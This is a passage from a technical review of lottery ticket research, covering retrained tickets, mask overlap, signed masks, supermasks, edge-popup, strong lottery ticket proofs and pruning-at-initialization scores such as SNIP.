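The separately pruned networks are the fairest comparison because they are as accurate as the tickets. They disagree with one another nearly twice as often as the tickets do, and combining them gains four times as much. So ResNet-50 can reach noticeably different solutions to ImageNet at this size and accuracy, but retraining one ticket does not produce them.

The MNIST results are similar. The tickets disagreed with each other on 0.4% of the digits, and the separately pruned networks disagreed with each other on 2.1%. As a control on LeNet-5, Evci and colleagues also trained the pruned network further from its final weights, without rewinding. The resulting networks disagreed with the original pruned network on 0.77% of the digits, and the tickets disagreed with it on 0.89%. Rewinding to initialization therefore changed the predictions hardly more than further training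 from the final weights did.

Evci and colleagues conclude that tickets relearn the pruned network's solution, and call the two solutions "almost identical". This fits LeNet-5 better than ResNet-50, where the tickets and the pruned network gave different answers for about one image in eleven. The ResNet-50 experiment had no control for continued training, so we cannot tell how much of this disagreement is ordinary training noise.

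If a ticket relearns the solution it was pruned from, that also explains other findings about tickets. Tickets found on large datasets work on smaller ones but not the reverse, as is true of ordinary trained networks. Changing a ticket's starting weights does little harm as long as it still starts close enough to reach the same solution. This explanation also weakens the idea that tickets succeed because of a lucky start, since their useful information comes from a network that has already learned the task.

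### Why training returns to the same region

Unlike the usual recipe, Evci and colleagues did not rewind between pruning steps, though they expected that extra rewinding would strengthen the effect. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied the usual recipe round by round on residual networks trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

In a network with three weights, a mask that deletes the third confines training to the plane where the third weight is zero. Paul and colleagues call such a plane, or its equivalent in more dimensions, an axial subspace. They also define a low-error region around a trained network with weights $w$. It contains every setting $w'$ whose error is at most $\varepsilon$ above that of $w$, provided no error barrier lies on the straight line between $w$ and $w'$. They set $\varepsilon$ to the normal variation in error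 between dense training runs.

Suppose the trained weights are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.02, and the low-error region extends 0.1 in every direction. Deleting the third weight moves the network by only 0.02, which keeps it inside the region. Deleting the second as well moves it by about 0.5, and the line of networks that use only the first weight lies outside the region. If the region instead extended 0.6 in the second weight's direction, that line would pass through it. A good solution with only one weight would then exist, but training would still have to find it.

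When Paul and colleagues deleted weights in the early rounds, the network stayed inside its low-error region. In later rounds the deletion pushed it out, but training from the rewound weights led back in. This continued for as long as the sparse networks matched the dense network's accuracy. When they stopped matching it, the retrained network also landed outside the previous network's region. After rewinding to initialization or a very early step, successive networks no longer shared a region, and the sparse networks no longer matched the dense network's accuracy. Successive networks did share a region with rewinding to step 2,000 on CIFAR-10 and step 5,000 on ImageNet.

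The mask alone cannot explain why training returns to the same region, because a subspace with thousands of dimensions could contain many other good solutions. Paul and colleagues therefore tested how easily they could divert training. They moved the rewound weights in a random direction, by the same distance that the next pruning step would move them, and trained again. Whenever pruning worked, training from the moved weights also reached a solution linearly connected to the previous one. By the rewinding step, a fairly large neighborhood of weight settings in these sparse networks led to one region.

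The same geometry limits how much a researcher can delete at once. For a bowl-shaped error surface, Paul and colleagues use an earlier result about random subspaces. A subspace at distance $R$ from the bottom of the bowl will very probably meet the low-error region if it has more dimensions than

$$d^* = D - \sum_i \frac{r_i^2}{R^2 + r_i^2}$$

Here $D$ is the number of weights before the deletion and $r_i$ is how far the region extends along its $i$-th main direction. For example, if a network has 100 weights and its region extends 1 in every direction, a deletion that moves the network by 0.5 makes each term of the sum 0.8 and $d^*$ 20, so it can remove up to 80 weights. If the deletion moves the network by 2, each term is 0.2 and it can remove only 20. Heavily pruned networks have narrower regions, so the later rounds have to be small.

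This formula predicted fairly well when deleting weights at random would work. Deleting the smallest weights worked slightly better than the formula allowed, because the error tends to change slowly along the directions of those weights. The success of moderate random deletions means that many different masks reach the same low-error region, so a count of working masks may mostly measure redundancy rather than the number of distinct solutions.

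Each sparse network in the chain was linearly connected to the next, but on ImageNet a barrier lay between the earliest matching network and the sparsest. Researchers also dispute whether a ticket lies in the same region as the dense network. Paul and colleagues found a small barrier between the dense network and the first pruned one on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Adnan and colleagues attribute such barriers to variance collapse, in which the signals inside an averaged network vary less from input to input than in either original. After they rescaled the signals to correct for this, the barrier between the dense network and the ticket stayed small even with 90% of the weights removed. Rescaling changes the averaged network, so their test is easier to pass than one along a plain straight line, and both findings can be true.

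### Repeating the search from the same starting weights

In *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, Grosse and Backes (2020) ran the full cycle of training, pruning and resetting five times from each of five sets of starting weights, letting the training randomness vary. They used a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images, and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. The five masks from each start make ten pairs, so the five starts gave fifty comparisons per setting.

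To judge the overlap between two masks, they needed to know how much two random masks would share. If a layer has $N$ weights and each mask keeps $t$ of them, the chance that exactly $x$ weights are in both is

$$p(x) = \frac{\binom{t}{x}\binom{N-t}{t-x}}{\binom{N}{t}}$$

If two random masks each keep $t$ of a layer's $N$ weights, they share on average a fraction $t/N$ of the weights they keep. For example, two random masks that each keep 5% of a layer share about 5% of those kept weights.

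The masks from one set of starting weights overlapped about as much as chance predicts. For the small network on CIFAR-10, the chance level was about 5%, and overlaps in the two largest layers clustered around it. Overlaps in small layers varied more, reaching about 20%, as the formula predicts for layers with few weights. (The paper gives the pruning level for this comparison as both 90% and 95%, and a chance level of 5% fits 95%.) When the masks kept half the weights, only about 2% to 3% of the weights were in none of the five masks. Five random masks would miss $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

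Grosse and Backes conclude that an untrained network has a distribution over capable subnetworks instead of a single winner. If that is right, the starting weights barely constrain the choice of mask. Of the results in the lottery ticket literature, this one sounds most like a set of candidates to select from, but there are three reasons for caution.

Some of these masks were not winning tickets. The small networks were most accurate after one or two pruning steps, but the overlap comparisons used masks from the third or fourth step, when accuracy had begun to fall.

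Comparing masks position by position can also miss a shared structure, because two runs may learn the same features in different units.

Grosse and Backes tried to rule out this possibility by comparing the networks' outputs. If two tickets were the same network with its units in a different order, the distance between their outputs would be zero. The distance was never zero, but this shows only that no two tickets were exact copies, and separate training runs almost never produce exact copies. Even Evci's LeNet-5 tickets, which shared both a mask and starting weights, gave different answers for 0.4% of the digits. A useful test would compare the distance between different tickets with the distance between retrainings of one ticket, or count the inputs on which the predicted class changes.

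Tickets from different starting weights produced slightly more similar outputs than tickets from the same starting weights, so sharing an initialization did not make the final functions more similar.

Grosse and Backes then fixed part of the training randomness and repeated the experiment. On Fashion-MNIST, the overlap in the third and fourth layers rose to 30–40%, compared with about 10% expected by chance. Accuracy was also slightly higher. Even networks trained on different datasets had some overlap above chance. So the variety of masks in the main experiment depended heavily on events during training, such as the order of the examples.

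### Early divergence and later repetition

The two lines of evidence come from different parts of training. Grosse and Backes restarted from initialization, when small differences in the order of examples can still lead a network to different solutions. Evci and colleagues restarted with a mask from a finished run, usually with partly trained weights. By then, most of what determines the outcome is already set.

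The change appears within a single search in the pruning rounds of Paul and colleagues. The dense network was not yet stable at their rewinding step, so the first pruned network ended in a slightly different region from the dense one on the two harder datasets. It was just as accurate, because a network that keeps 80% of its weights can still reach many good solutions. After that, successive solutions stayed linearly connected until accuracy dropped.

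To measure the effect of example order, Evci and colleagues gave a pruned LeNet-5 one set of new random weights, kept its mask, and trained it with five different example orders. The trained networks disagreed on 3.2% of the digits, compared with 3.5% when the starting weights also differed. Example order alone produced almost all the variety, so the mask and starting weights did not determine which solution these sparse networks reached. The tickets, which had the same mask but their original weights, disagreed on only 0.4%.

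None of these experiments measures how often tickets from separate searches disagree when the searches all start from one initialization. Grosse and Backes had such tickets but did not count changed predictions, and Evci's separately pruned networks had different starting weights. The LeNet-5 control suggests that, at least for small networks, the disagreement rate would be close to the one for different starting weights. The barriers that Frankle and colleagues found between copies of a network made at initialization suggest the same for large networks.

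This is evidence that different training runs from one initialization can reach different solutions. Each finished network has one of them, which its ticket mostly reproduces. Grosse and Backes describe a distribution over these possible outcomes, rather than a Bayesian mixture of solutions within one network.

These ensembles come closer to a mixture than any individual network does. Their members make different predictions, each one affects the combined output, and a researcher can remove one without damaging the others. They fail only the third test, because nothing raises or lowers a member's share as evidence comes in. But they have these properties because researchers trained five separate networks and combined their answers. If a single network already combined several independent solutions, we would expect smaller gains from adding more, and combining separately pruned networks gained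 2.15 points on ImageNet.

### One mask with many starting weights

Reusing a mask with new starting weights can help to separate what the mask determines from what the weights determine. As the previous section described, Adnan and colleagues reordered a mask so that it lined up with the units of a second network, which improved its accuracy. They also repeated the disagreement test, using ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and a version four times wider on CIFAR-100, with 90% of the weights removed:

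| Group of five networks | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 disagreement | CIFAR-10 ensemble gain | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 disagreement | CIFAR-100 ensemble gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ticket, retrained | 91.2% | 3.5% | 0.3 | 75.4% | 11.7% | 0.6 |
| Separately pruned networks | 91.1% | 9.3% | 2.2 | 74.5% | 25.9% | 4.8 |
| Reordered mask, new weights | 89.4% | 10.7% | 2.4 | 72.5% | 27.8% | 5.4 |
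| Original mask, new weights | 88.7% | 11.3% | 2.4 | 71.1% | 29.0% | 5.1 |

Adnan and colleagues emphasize that reordered masks give far more diverse networks than retrained tickets do. To correct for accuracy, we can divide disagreement by the error rate. The result is 0.40 for the tickets on CIFAR-10 and 0.47 on CIFAR-100, but almost exactly 1.0 for the other three groups on both datasets. By this measure, networks that use one mask with different starting weights differ from each other as much as networks from separate searches do. The mask makes good accuracy easier to reach, but which pictures the network gets wrong depends on the mask together with the rewound weights.

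Adnan and colleagues also report that, in a wider ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the solution from the reordered mask lies in the same linearly connected region as the ticket and the dense network once the units are in matching order. If so, two networks with no barrier between them can still classify about one image in ten differently. Neither the presence nor the absence of a barrier establishes whether two networks compute the same function.

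The alignment is imperfect because finding the best order is a very hard computational problem and the method uses only an approximate search. The search works better in wider networks, so the reordered masks came closer to the ticket's accuracy as the networks grew wider. On ImageNet, they beat the original masks by up to about two percentage points but stayed well short of the ticket. Poor alignment could cause some of the disagreement in the table, although the separately pruned networks, which needed no alignment, were just as diverse relative to their error.

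In *Find a Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) transferred both the mask and the sign of each surviving weight at the end of training. Together these form a signed mask, with an entry of +1, −1 or 0 for each weight. They then multiplied the magnitudes of a new network's random starting weights by this signed mask. For example, if the signed mask is (+1, 0, +1, +1, −1) and the new starting weights are −0.2, 0.1, 0.4, −0.3 and 0.15, the sparse network starts from 0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.3 and −0.15.

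Earlier studies disagreed about whether signs matter, and in the first attempt by Oh and colleagues, on CIFAR-100, a signed mask did no better than an ordinary one when every weight had a new random size. The cause was the normalization layers, which rescale and shift the signals inside a network using a few trained values of their own. When Oh and colleagues kept those values and randomized only the other weights, the new network came close to the original sparse network's accuracy, and its solution was linearly connected to the original's.

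To remove the need for trained normalization values, they trained the source network with a random blend of its current and initial normalization values at every step, so it learned to work with either. Signed masks from these networks worked on new random weights without any other trained values. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with 27% of its weights reached 74.5% accuracy by this method, and a new random network with its signed mask reached 74.7%, against 75.3% for the dense network. Two other designs gave similar results, although at heavier pruning both the source and the new network fell further behind the dense one. One of these designs, MobileNetV2, scored about 66% with 21% of its weights left, against 69% for the dense version.

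Because the signed mask works for any random start, it is best understood as a compressed record of a trained solution. The mask records which connections matter, the signs record whether each one raises or lowers the next unit's input, and gradient descent can fill in the sizes of the weights. Oh and colleagues tested the new networks' accuracy and linear connectivity but not how often they disagree. The ResNet-20 results of Adnan and colleagues suggest that the new networks might still give different answers on many individual pictures.

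### What a ticket preserves in a toy network

Two solutions in a network that classifies photographs are hard to compare beyond their predictions. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* uses a task simple enough that the solution can be read from the weights. The network receives a list of on-off variables and must output whether a logical formula is true. The formula is true if at least one of its four-variable clauses has all its variables on. The network multiplies the variables by a matrix $C_0$, then passes the result to one hidden layer with weights $W_1$. The product $C_1 = W_1C_0$ shows how strongly each hidden unit responds to each original variable.

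Training produces recognizable patterns in $C_1$ that the study calls codes. A unit that pushes the answer toward "true" tends to respond positively to all four variables of a clause, while a unit that pushes toward "false" tends to respond positively to one and negatively to the other three. A clause usually has codes on several units, and a unit can carry codes for several clauses.

One experiment trained a dense network with 32 hidden units, deleted half of the weights in $W_1$, reset the rest to their initial values and retrained. The resulting ticket scored 76.7%, compared with 77.1% for the dense network and 73.6% for a network with a random mask of the same size. The ticket rebuilt 53% of the dense network's codes on the same units, against 20% for the random mask. Other runs also counted a clause's code as rebuilt if it reappeared on any unit, and this count was consistently higher.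 In one run, a unit began sparse training with a code that would have been its fourth, but by the end that code was on another unit and the first unit had three.

A ticket in this network therefore preserves the patterns that the task needs, but their positions can vary somewhat. Comparing masks or units position by position would make two such networks look different even when they share most of their codes. The overlap measure of Grosse and Backes could not detect this kind of similarity. The toy study also describes trained networks that reach similar accuracy with quite different codes, so the networks do not always differ only in where the codes are placed.

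The study also measured how much of the solution was present before sparse training began. It counted a place in $C_1$ as nearly right if at most one of its four signs was wrong. Just after masking and resetting, about 37% of places were nearly right in both the ticket and the randomly masked network. Of the places that held a code at the end of training, 69% had been nearly right at the start in the ticket, compared with 55% in the randomly masked network. The ticket therefore started with about as many nearly right places as chance would give, but more of them went on to hold a code.

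Many nearly right patterns present at initialization disappeared during dense training. A pattern was more likely to disappear if its unit already carried several others, since codes on one unit interfere with each other. This competition among initial candidates is the closest match in these studies to the picture of training as selection. But each candidate is only one unit's response to one clause. None computes the formula, and an accurate network needs many of them together, including ones on different units for different clauses. Ordinary training also changes the weights to complete the patterns it keeps, so they are starting points for a solution rather than rival solutions whose shares training could adjust.

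The study states that its explanation of tickets is limited to small networks that compute logical formulas. The results held in versions with up to 256 hidden units. Photographs and text have no known list of correct codes to look for, so a similar test on larger models would first need a reliable way to identify the features they use.

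## Subnetworks of random networks that work without weight training

The tickets described so far all needed training after researchers had chosen their masks. But some masks, applied to a network whose weights still have their random starting values, leave a subnetwork that already classifies images well. Such a mask is called a supermask, and the subnetwork is called a strong lottery ticket. At first, this seems to be the best evidence that a network holds finished solutions before it has seen any data.

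### Supermasks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, came across supermasks while testing why the original recipe works. When they froze the deleted weights at their starting values instead of at zero, the subnetworks usually trained less well. They think this is because most of the weights that end up small were ones that training moved toward zero. Suppose one weight starts at 0.3 and ends at 0.02, while another starts at 0.05 and ends at 0.6. The recipe sets the first weight to zero, close to where training took it, and returns the second to 0.05. Applying the mask alone therefore makes some of the same changes as training, which Zhou and colleagues sum up as "masking is training".

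Zhou and colleagues tested whether a mask might help a network even with no training afterwards. An untrained LeNet-300-100 gets about 10% of MNIST digits right, which is chance, and a random mask does not improve it. A mask that kept only the weights that were largest after training, but at their untrained values, raised accuracy to nearly 40%. They had also found that the signs of a ticket's starting weights matter much more than their sizes, so they tried keeping only weights that ended up large and still had their original sign. That raised accuracy to about 80%. Replacing every remaining weight with a constant of the same sign raised it to 86%.

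These masks still came from a finished training run. Zhou and colleagues then trained masks directly. They froze the random weights, gave each one a probability of staying in the network, and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent. At every step, a random draw for each weight decided whether it stayed. In some runs they also scaled up the surviving weights to make up for the missing ones, doubling them if half were gone. The table shows their best results for weights of constant size and random sign:

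| Network and data | Mask chosen by rule | Trained mask | Trained mask with scaling | Trained weights, no mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, MNIST | 86.3% | 96.4% | 98.0% | 97.7% |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 37.4% | 66.3% | 66.0% | 69.2% |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 39.7% | 66.2% | 72.5% | 75.4% |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 41.0% | 65.4% | 76.5% | 78.3% |

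They conclude that a network at initialization "already contains powerful subnetworks that work well without training".

### Edge-popup

The random draws almost never produce the same subnetwork twice, which makes the training signal noisy. Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, removed the draws. Their algorithm, edge-popup, gives each weight a score, and each layer uses only the $k\%$ of its weights with the highest scores. The weights never change. After each batch of examples, the score of the connection from unit $u$ to unit $v$ changes by

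$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\,Z_u\,w_{uv}$$

Here $w_{uv}$ is the weight, $Z_u$ is the output of $u$, $I_v$ is the total input to $v$, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Suppose the loss rises with the input to $v$ at a slope of 0.3. If $u$ outputs 2 and the weight is −0.5, the connection lowers that input by 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, its score rises by 0.1 × 0.3 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.03. If the weight were +0.5, the score would fall by 0.03. The update also changes the scores of weights outside the subnetwork, so they can return later.

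Ordinary gradient descent would change the weight by $-\alpha\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}Z_u$. Edge-popup changes the score by this quantity multiplied by the weight, so it uses the same signal as weight training, from the same labeled examples. Ramanujan and colleagues ran it for 100 epochs.

On CIFAR-10, a subnetwork made of half the untrained weights in a wide enough six-layer convolutional network matched the accuracy of the same dense network after normal training. Keeping between 30% and 70% of the weights worked best. Ramanujan and colleagues suggest that this is because the number of possible subnetworks is largest near 50%. Ten weights, for example, have 252 subsets of five but only 45 subsets of two. Wider networks also did better when the number of weights kept stayed the same, which fits the idea that having more possible subnetworks helps.

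On ImageNet, random subnetworks did not match their own dense networks, but they did match smaller trained ones:

| Network | Weights in use | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, trained | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, random weights, 30% kept | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Wide ResNet-50, trained | 69 million | 78.1% |
| ResNet-50, random weights, 30% kept | 7.6 million | 68.6% |
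| ResNet-50, trained | 25 million | 76.1% |

The random weights in this table also had a constant size and a random sign, so each connection in a subnetwork is a fixed positive number, its negative, or zero. With normally distributed weights, the Wide ResNet-50 subnetwork reached only 68%.

In a related 2021 result, Diffenderfer and Kailkhura proved that a large enough random network contains several untrained subnetworks that match the accuracy of a trained dense network and still work when their weights, their signals or both can take only two values. They call this the multi-prize lottery ticket hypothesis. Because the result concerns only accuracy, it doesn't establish whether the subnetworks are rival solutions that disagree with each other.

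In a variant from *Slot Machines* (2021), every connection has a few fixed random values, and training only picks one of them. With two values per connection, LeNet-300-100 reached 97.0% accuracy on MNIST, and with eight it reached 98.2%. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer convolutional network with eight values per connection beat the same network trained conventionally.

### How large the random network must be

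Ramanujan and colleagues gave an informal reason to expect random networks to contain good subnetworks. Suppose each subnetwork has a tiny chance $q$ of being close enough to a good trained network, and there are $S$ subnetworks. The chance that all of them miss is about $(1-q)^S$, which approaches zero as the network gets wider. This treats the subnetworks as independent, as did the lottery calculation that failed for Martinelli's student networks.

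In 2020, three groups replaced this argument with proofs. Each begins with a target network of width $d$ and depth $l$, with limits on the size of its weights, and asks how large a random network must be before some mask turns it into a close copy. Close means that the two outputs differ by at most $\varepsilon$ on every input up to a fixed size. All three proofs use a random network of depth $2l$. They differ in the width it needs:

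| Proof | Width of the random network, leaving out constants | Distribution of the random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* | $d^5l^2/\varepsilon^2$ | Uniform |
| Orseau, Hutter and Rivasplata (2020), in *Logarithmic Pruning is All You Need* | $d^2\log(dl/\varepsilon)$ | Concentrated near zero |
| Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* | $d\log(dl/\varepsilon)$ | Uniform, normal and many others |

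For a ten-layer target network with 100 units per layer and an error of 0.01, Orseau and colleagues calculate that the proof by Malach and colleagues requires up to $2 \times 10^{15}$ random units for each target weight, while their own proof requires at most 630.

Pensia and colleagues proved that, with high probability, a single random network contains a copy of every target network of the given width and depth, not just of one particular target. Later theorems, collected in the survey by Liu and colleagues, extend such results to convolutional and residual networks, and reduce the random network's depth from $2l$ to $l+1$ by making it somewhat wider.

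### Imitating one weight with a sum

The proof by Malach and colleagues looks for random weights that happen to be close to each target weight. That is slow. A random number between −1 and 1 has a 2% chance of being within 0.02 of 0.37, so finding one takes about 50 draws on average. Pensia and colleagues instead add up several random numbers. Take the six numbers 0.81, −0.46, 0.23, −0.62, 0.58 and −0.12. None of them is close to 0.37, but two of their subsets have a sum that is:

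$$0.81 - 0.46 = 0.35 \qquad\qquad 0.58 + 0.23 - 0.46 = 0.35$$

Six numbers have 64 subsets, counting the empty one, and no other subset gets closer. Each added number doubles the count, because every existing subset can be kept as it is or extended with the new number. If the seventh number is 0.18, there are 128 subsets, and three of them add up to exactly 0.37, including 0.81 − 0.62 + 0.18.

Each added number doubles the number of subset sums but widens their range only slightly, so the gaps between neighboring sums shrink exponentially. Coming within $\varepsilon$ of a target therefore takes about $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ numbers, compared with about $1/\varepsilon$ when a single number must match. Pensia and colleagues rely on George Lueker's 1998 theorem that, for some constant $C$, $C\log(2/\varepsilon)$ random numbers between −1 and 1 are very likely to have subsets whose sums come within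 $\varepsilon$ of every target from −0.5 to 0.5 at once.

A network can add numbers in this way because each unit sums its inputs. Suppose a signal $x$ passes through six hidden units, with the six numbers as incoming weights and outgoing weights of 1. If the units pass signals on unchanged, the output is the sum of the six numbers times $x$, and deleting four connections leaves $0.35x$. The extra hidden layer is why the random network has to be twice as deep as the target. To work with ReLU units, the proof uses the identity $wx = \mathrm{ReLU}(wx) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-wx)$, with one group of units for positive values of $x$ and another for negative ones.

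Orseau and colleagues build each weight from pieces of decreasing size, much like a binary expansion. For example, 0.37 is roughly 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + 1/128. They draw the random weights from a distribution with many values near zero, so that small pieces are available.

Pensia and colleagues tested the subset-sum method on a network with 397,000 weights that scored 97.19% on MNIST. For each weight, they drew about 21 random numbers and used a solver to find the subset whose sum was closest to that weight. The rebuilt network had the same accuracy and kept 3.7 million of the random numbers, about nine for each original weight. The solver took 21.5 hours on 36 processor cores. The method also required a trained network to supply the weights to imitate.

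### Attention and transformers

Transformers needed a new proof because their attention mechanism multiplies signals together. Attention computes a query vector and a key vector from each input, using a separate weight matrix for each, and compares the query of one input with the keys of the others. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, noticed that this comparison depends only on the product of the two matrices. Two random matrices multiplied together already have the two-layer structure that the subset-sum argument requires, so attention needs no extra layers. For inputs of dimension $d$ and $H$ attention heads (parallel copies of the mechanism), their proof needs hidden vectors with on the order of $d\log(Hd^{3/2}/\varepsilon)$ entries. They extended the theorem to whole transformers, but only without the normalization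 layers that most transformers have.

In a small test with artificial data, the subnetworks' error fell as $0.8\,e^{-0.06n}$, where $n$ is the size of the hidden vectors, so increasing $n$ from 50 to 100 cuts the error from 0.04 to 0.002. The researchers also ran edge-popup on three versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, with random weights. When they gave the query and key weights larger starting values than usual, as in their proof, the subnetworks predicted text better and approached the performance of trained models.

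### Finding the mask

The theorems guarantee that a good mask exists but give no practical way to find one. Orseau and colleagues write that "pruning is as hard as learning." Malach and colleagues point out that, because a random network contains a copy of every small network, an algorithm that always found the best mask would also solve the general problem of training small networks. Under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can do that for every dataset.

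Edge-popup needs a researcher to set the share of weights that each layer keeps. Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Double-Scoring* that even a network with 950 weights in three layers has over 18 million combinations of these shares. Their method adds a dummy score for every real one and selects the top half of all the scores in a layer. Dummy scores in the top half select no weights, so the share of real weights kept can settle at any level during training.

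Christopherson and colleagues tested several masks on the random starting weights of a network for FashionMNIST. With 90% of the weights removed, random masks scored 8.9%, which is about chance, and edge-popup scored 77.7%. Masks from iterative magnitude pruning scored 64.2% with the starting weights restored and no retraining. Double-scoring reached 78.0% at the same sparsity, so in this comparison its advantage over edge-popup was convenience more than accuracy. When edge-popup was set to delete 95% of the weights, its score fell to 60.6%.

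Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, replaced the yes-or-no decision about each weight with a gate that can be partly open. The gate is $\max(0, \min(1, \mu + \epsilon))$, where $\mu$ is a trained number and $\epsilon$ is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. A gate with $\mu = 0.4$ is at least partly open 79% of the time. Training lowers the loss plus a penalty on the expected number of open gates. After training, the mask keeps every weight with a positive $\mu$.

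Their subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50 reached 88% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 90.5% of the weights removed. They report that edge-popup had to keep half of the weights to reach the same accuracy. On MNIST they got 96% from LeNet-300-100, less than the 97.8% Zhou and colleagues got from the same design in 2019 with ordinary random initial weights. For the vision transformer Swin-T, they report 80% on CIFAR-10 with half the weights removed, compared with 87% after full training. They describe their transformer results as the first of their kind, but Otsuka and colleagues cite earlier work that found such subnetworks in a one-layer transformer and in transformers for graphs.

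### What "contains" means in these theorems

A random network contains nearly every small network in the way that a page of random letters contains nearly every short sentence, because crossing out the other letters leaves the sentence. Finding each letter takes about 26 random letters on average, so a 50-letter sentence needs a page of roughly 1,300. The page doesn't show which sentence is true or interesting, since it contains the opposite sentence too, and a reader who sees it without the crossings-out learns nothing.

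A random network large enough for the theorem by Pensia and colleagues contains a subnetwork that recognizes digits, another that classifies every 3 as an 8, and another that labels digits by some arbitrary rule. Because the theorem covers harmless and harmful solutions alike, it has limited implications for alignment arguments in which a deceptive solution is present from the start.

The construction also gives different solutions similar shares of the masks. Suppose a researcher has 21 random numbers between −1 and 1 for each weight. These numbers have about 2.1 million subsets, and on average about 9,000 of them sum to within 0.01 of any given target near zero. For a target of 0.5, the average is about 8,600. The number of masks is therefore nearly the same for these targets, whereas a Bayesian mixture gives its hypotheses different prior weights.

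The weights were set at random before the task came up, so they cannot contain information about it. Whatever makes the subnetwork good at recognizing digits must come from the mask. Zhou and colleagues note that the whole subnetwork can be stored as a mask plus the seed of the random number generator, and the same weights can serve for several tasks with a different mask for each. The mask is useless without those particular weights, but they act only as a code in which the mask specifies the solution.

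The lower bound in Pensia and colleagues' paper comes from counting masks. A network of $N$ weights has $2^N$ masks, so it can yield at most $2^N$ different functions. Imitating every possible 100-by-100 weight matrix to a precision of 0.01 requires at least $100^{10{,}000}$ different functions, and therefore at least 66,000 weights, whatever their values.

Choosing a mask is therefore a form of training. It needs labeled examples and many epochs, and edge-popup even uses the same gradients as weight training. But weight training can change a weight to any value, while a mask can only keep it or set it to zero.

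Malach and colleagues also showed that removing individual connections is more powerful than removing only whole units. Choosing which whole units to remove is about as powerful as training only the last layer on top of fixed random units, which cannot efficiently approximate even one ReLU unit. Most of the random units are therefore not useful as they are, and a mask has to make useful units from them by removing individual connections.

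Orseau and colleagues go further and suggest that an important part of what gradient descent does may be to prune connections by driving their weights to zero. The theorems are consistent with this, but they show only that pruning could replace weight training, not that ordinary training works by pruning. Frankle and Carbin's winning tickets are evidence against the idea that training only prunes, because the surviving weights moved further during training than the others did.

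### Whether the masked solutions compete

The theorems cover every small target network, so solutions inside a random network can make different predictions. It is less clear how much the masks that solve one task differ in what they compute. The two subsets that sum to 0.35 give the same function, and the 9,000 subsets near a given target would give nearly the same one. Much of the variety among masks must be redundancy of this kind. None of the experiments above measured how often two supermasks for one task make different predictions.

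Before the mask is applied, the solution has no distinctive effect on the output. The six numbers sum to 0.42, which happens to be close to 0.37, but the sum is still 0.42 when the target is −0.50, which the subset 0.58 − 0.46 − 0.62 matches exactly. The 0.42 can be split into the subset that sums to 0.35 and a remainder of 0.07, but it can be split this way for any of the 64 subsets, and nothing in the unmasked sum favors one of them. Consistent with this, an untrained network scores at chance, and Ramanujan and colleagues found that edge-popup's accuracy gets worse as the share of surviving weights approaches 100%, where the outputs are random.

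The trained masks of Zhou and colleagues come closest to shares that follow predictive success. Each weight has a probability of staying in the network. Together these probabilities define a probability for every possible mask, and training raises the probability of masks that do well. This resembles a distribution over hypotheses, but it is stored in trained numbers separate from the network's weights. It also cannot favor two different solutions at once. To give equal probability to the subsets {0.81, −0.46} and {0.58, 0.23, −0.46}, training would have to always keep −0.46 and keep each of the other three numbers half of the time. Because the draws are independent, each intended subset would come up only one time in eight. The other draws would give sums from −0.46 to 1.16, none close to 0.37.

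Both subsets need −0.46, so deleting it to remove one solution also breaks the other. The closest remaining sum is 0.81 + 0.23 − 0.62 = 0.42. In the stronger theorems, target weights in the same layer also share random units, which keeps the network small. In a much larger random network, a researcher could delete any one subnetwork and probably find another that does the same job. That would show how many masks are available, but not that the deleted subnetwork was a separate part of the network before someone chose its mask.

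## Pruning before training begins

Finding a good mask has so far required either training the dense network many times or training the mask itself for many epochs. If an untrained network contained complete solutions that stood out from the rest of it, researchers should be able to find them with much less computation by scoring each weight, keeping the weights with the best scores, and training only those. Several groups have tried this since 2018, mostly to save computing time. Their results also show whether researchers can recognize good candidates before training.

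### Three ways to score an untrained weight

The first such method came from Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*. They wanted to know how much the loss would change if they deleted a single connection. Trying every deletion would take a separate calculation for each weight, so they multiplied each weight $w_j$ by a switch $c_j$ set to 1 and calculated how steeply the loss $L$ changes as the switch begins to close:

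$$s_j = \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial c_j}\right| = \left|w_j\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_j}\right|$$

SNIP scores each weight by multiplying it by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and ignoring the sign, so a weight of 0.5 with a slope of −0.2 scores 0.1. One calculation on a batch of about 100 examples scores every weight. SNIP then deletes the weights with the lowest scores and trains the rest as usual. Edge-popup uses the same product but keeps its sign and adds it up over many epochs.

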